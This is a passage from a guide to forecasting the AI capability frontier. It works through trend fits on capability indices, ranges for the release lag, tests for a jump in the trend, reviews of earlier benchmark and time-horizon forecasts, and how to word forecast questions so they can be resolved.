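| Google's Gemini Pro models | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), 146.72 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.63 | 14.6 | 173.8 |

Opus 4 was almost four points behind o3, so some of Anthropic's faster pace may reflect catching up. Google's series covers only eight months. A forecaster who uses the highest of the three extrapolations to predict the industry's record in April 2027 will tend to forecast too high, because the steepest line is often steep partly by chance.

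Model families within a lab can mislead in the same way. dprkay fitted Anthropic's recent models without the Mythos class and got a slope of 34.8 AECI points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The weaker models can't keep improving faster than the stronger ones without eventually overtaking them. dprkay suspects Anthropic now trains its Opus models partly on outputs from Mythos, which would let them catch up. But Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line, so this explanation seems incomplete.

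### Step 5: put a range on the release lag

The public record sets a lower limit on the capability frontier, and the release lag determines how far above that limit the frontier is likely to be. The documented cases from 2026 suggest a lag of about one to four months. The lag was at least 47 days for Mythos 5.2 and at most 15 weeks for Fable 5. GPT-4's lag was longer, at seven months.

As explained earlier, the public slope equals the true slope only if the lag is constant, so the forecaster should repeat the calculation with a constant lag, a growing one and a shrinking one. For the line from o3 to GPT-5.5, with both models dated at release:

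true pace = 10.95 points / (length of the period − change in lag)

If the lag grew by three months over the 12.2-month period, the public record contains 9.2 months of progress, so the true pace was 14.2 points a year. If the lag shrank by three months, the record contains 15.2 months of progress, and the true pace was 8.6 points a year.

| Release lag from April 2025 to April 2026 | True pace | Capability frontier, April 2026 | Capability frontier, April 2027 | Public frontier, April 2027 |
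|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 month | 10.7 | 159.1 | 169.9 | 169.0 |
| Constant at 4 months | 10.7 | 161.8 | 172.5 | 169.0 |
| Grew from 1 month to 4 | 14.2 | 163.0 | 177.2 | 172.5 |
| Shrank from 4 months to 1 | 8.6 | 158.9 | 167.6 | 166.8 |

These forecasts assume that the pace doesn't change and that the lag stays at its April 2026 length. The one-year forecast is about 168 to 177 for the capability frontier and about 167 to 173 for the public frontier. The public range is narrower because it doesn't include the unreleased lead.

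The two rows with a constant lag give the same public forecast, so a forecaster who wants to know what customers will be able to buy can ignore the lag unless there is reason to think it is changing. If the lag kept growing by three months a year, the public frontier would reach only about 169, while the capability frontier would still reach 177.

### Step 6: test for a jump and hold back recent models

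The range in step 5 allows for uncertain dates but assumes steady progress. To check that assumption, a forecaster can include both a jump and a change of slope in the fit:

score = a + b·t + j·D + k·D·(t − t₀)

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date of the suspected break, and D is 0 before the break and 1 afterwards. The jump is j points, and the slope changes from b to b + k. The forecaster fits the line four times: with neither term, with only the jump, with only the change of slope, and with both. The version with both is the most flexible, so it will always match the data used in the fit at least as well as the others. The fair test is how well each version predicts AI models left out of the fit.

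Epoch AI's study of acceleration, described earlier, used this kind of test. To check that the result didn't depend on the choice of data, the researchers prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a new record on release
- only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- daily values on straight lines between records

They also dropped one observation or a block of days at a time to see whether the preferred curve would change. If removing one model changes which curve is preferred, the data can't support a confident choice between the curves.

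The forecast in the o3 and GPT-5.5 example is too low. The line at 10.7 points a year predicts a public record of about 165 in early December 2026, but the actual record, according to Globaia, was 174. That is also above the whole range for the public frontier in April 2027, more than four months later.

A shrinking release lag does not explain the miss. The record rose by almost 16 points in seven and a half months. At 10.7 points a year, that rise would take nearly 18 months, so the lag would have had to shrink by about ten months, and no completed lag on record is that long. Either the pace changed or labs that were improving faster than OpenAI took the lead.

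A jump could account for much of it. METR's comparison in March 2026 suggested that the best internal models were four to six months ahead of the public ones. If the public gained access to those internal models all at once and progress otherwise continued at the industry's usual 14 points a year, the record in early December would be about 172 to 174. But a steeper slope of about 25 points a year would produce the same score without any jump.

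The final score can't distinguish the two explanations, but the models released in between could help, as they did for Mythos Preview. The two forecasts for the following year are roughly 14 and 25 points.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues made one of the first careful attempts to forecast AI agents from release dates. Their preferred method has two steps. It first predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena from its release date, using only the best models available at each time, and then predicts a benchmark score from the rating:

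rating = c × release date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g × rating + h)))

The first equation is a straight line, and the second is an S-shaped curve like the one behind the ECI. Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting the equations to the older models and predicting the newer models' scores. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. Replacing the Arena rating with a summary of scores on other benchmarks lowered the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but Arena ratings were available for more of the leading models.

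Release date was also a better starting point than training compute in both two-step methods. Starting from compute, the error was 19.7 points for the method that used Arena ratings and 10.5 for the one that used the summary score. The researchers suggest that release date reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

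They then made two forecasts for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their simple agent, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best scores on public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research, where 1 is the expert level | 0.73 | No forecast |

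Judging by later results, the high-elicitation SWE-bench forecast of 87% in January was probably several points too high, though within the method's typical error. In August 2025 Aaron Staley, replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, put the best score at 75%, up from about 64% in April. At that pace, scores could still have reached 87% by January, but in late November Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

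Pimpale and colleagues worried that their forecast might be too cautious because it didn't allow for reasoning models, but it turned out to be too optimistic. One possible reason is that their curve assumes models can eventually reach 100%. If some problems are faulty or ambiguous, scores will level off below that.

Forecasters can't use leaderboard scores to judge the low-elicitation forecast, because it applies only to a simple agent with fixed limits. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with strong elicitation, but not until January 2028 with the simple agent. A forecaster who doesn't specify the tools could therefore be off by almost two years, even if they are right about the models.

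Forecasts of time horizons have run into similar difficulties. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of falling between about 15 and 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The longest at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours.

The forecast depended heavily on which period was used to estimate the doubling time. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), horizons had historically doubled every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. With a starting horizon of five hours at Opus 4.5's release, these rates give horizons of about 19, 23 and 39 hours at the end of 2026. The choice of period therefore accounts for most of the range that Cotra thought likely.

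Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model might have been hardly better than the old one or might already have passed the top of Cotra's likely range.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test can set both a lower and an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. Suppose a model solves all five tasks that each take a person about 16 hours. With so few tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 100%. The low end implies a 50% horizon of about 15 hours. The result sets no upper limit, because a model with a horizon of several months would also solve all five.

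METR has had this problem all year. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the larger suite it introduced in January soon had few tasks left that models couldn't do. Understanding AI pointed out that this made it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

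In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR thought the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, but it based that view partly on information from Anthropic.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues try to measure abilities above the earlier tasks' ceiling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical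 arguments.

The evaluation-design task has the opposite problem from the old suite. If every model fails, scores stay at zero until one succeeds, though models may have improved a great deal before then. Giving each design a partial score would reveal more than counting the useful ones.

A forecaster should keep separate series for open-ended tasks and software tasks, because progress on open-ended work, where reinforcement learning is harder to apply, may follow a different path. For the longer software tasks, the forecaster can link the old and new suites by running several older models on both, which shows how much the change of test alone moves the scores.

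Until a harder suite is available, a forecaster should enter a result near the ceiling in the fit as "at least 16 hours", just as the lag between closed and open-weight models is entered as a minimum when no open-weight model has caught up yet. Treating the estimate as exact can make progress look too fast or too slow. The ceiling affects the 80% horizon less.

### How to word a forecast question

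The answer to a forecast question can depend on which event counts. Suppose someone had asked whether an AI model would score at least 70% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2024. OpenAI announced on 20 December that o3 had scored 75.7%, and ARC Prize had run the test itself. The answer would be yes if the question required an announcement or an independent test, but no if the model had to be available to the public.

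In other cases the independent test comes last. METR published its result for Gemini 3 Pro eleven weeks after the release, so a question about the longest horizon among models released in 2025 could have had a different answer in December than in February. METR also warns that it may skip some models. A question that depends on METR's testing therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if no result appears.

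"Released" is ambiguous too, so the question should specify whether the term includes access for partners, as with Mythos Preview, or for approved customers, as with Mythos 5.2. It should also name the exact version.

At 14 ECI points a year, the 117 days between o3's announcement and its release correspond to about 4.5 points. Changing "released" to "announced" in a forecasting question can therefore matter as much as lowering the required score from 190 to 185.5. A question about the capability frontier is even harder to resolve, because an unreleased model may stay unknown for months. Such a question can be resolved at a set later date, using the evidence available by then about models that existed by the deadline.

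A forecasting question also has to specify the test. "Will AI complete tasks that take a person a day?" has no clear answer, because the length of task AI can complete depends heavily on where the tasks come from. Naam found that the 80% time horizons in AI 2027, a well-known forecast from April 2025, were 111 times as long as those OpenAI's internal data imply and 114 times as long as Google's.

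A workable question for the public frontier might read: "On 31 March 2028, will Epoch AI's table list a model with an ECI of at least 190 and a version release date no later than 31 December 2027?" The three months after the release deadline leave time for testing and would have covered the delay for Gemini 3 Pro. The question should state that a model's central estimate must reach 190, not just the top of its interval, and that later revisions won't change the answer. In case Epoch AI changes the scale, a fallback could require the model's lead over GPT-5 to be at least twice GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the current scale, that also means a score of at least 190.
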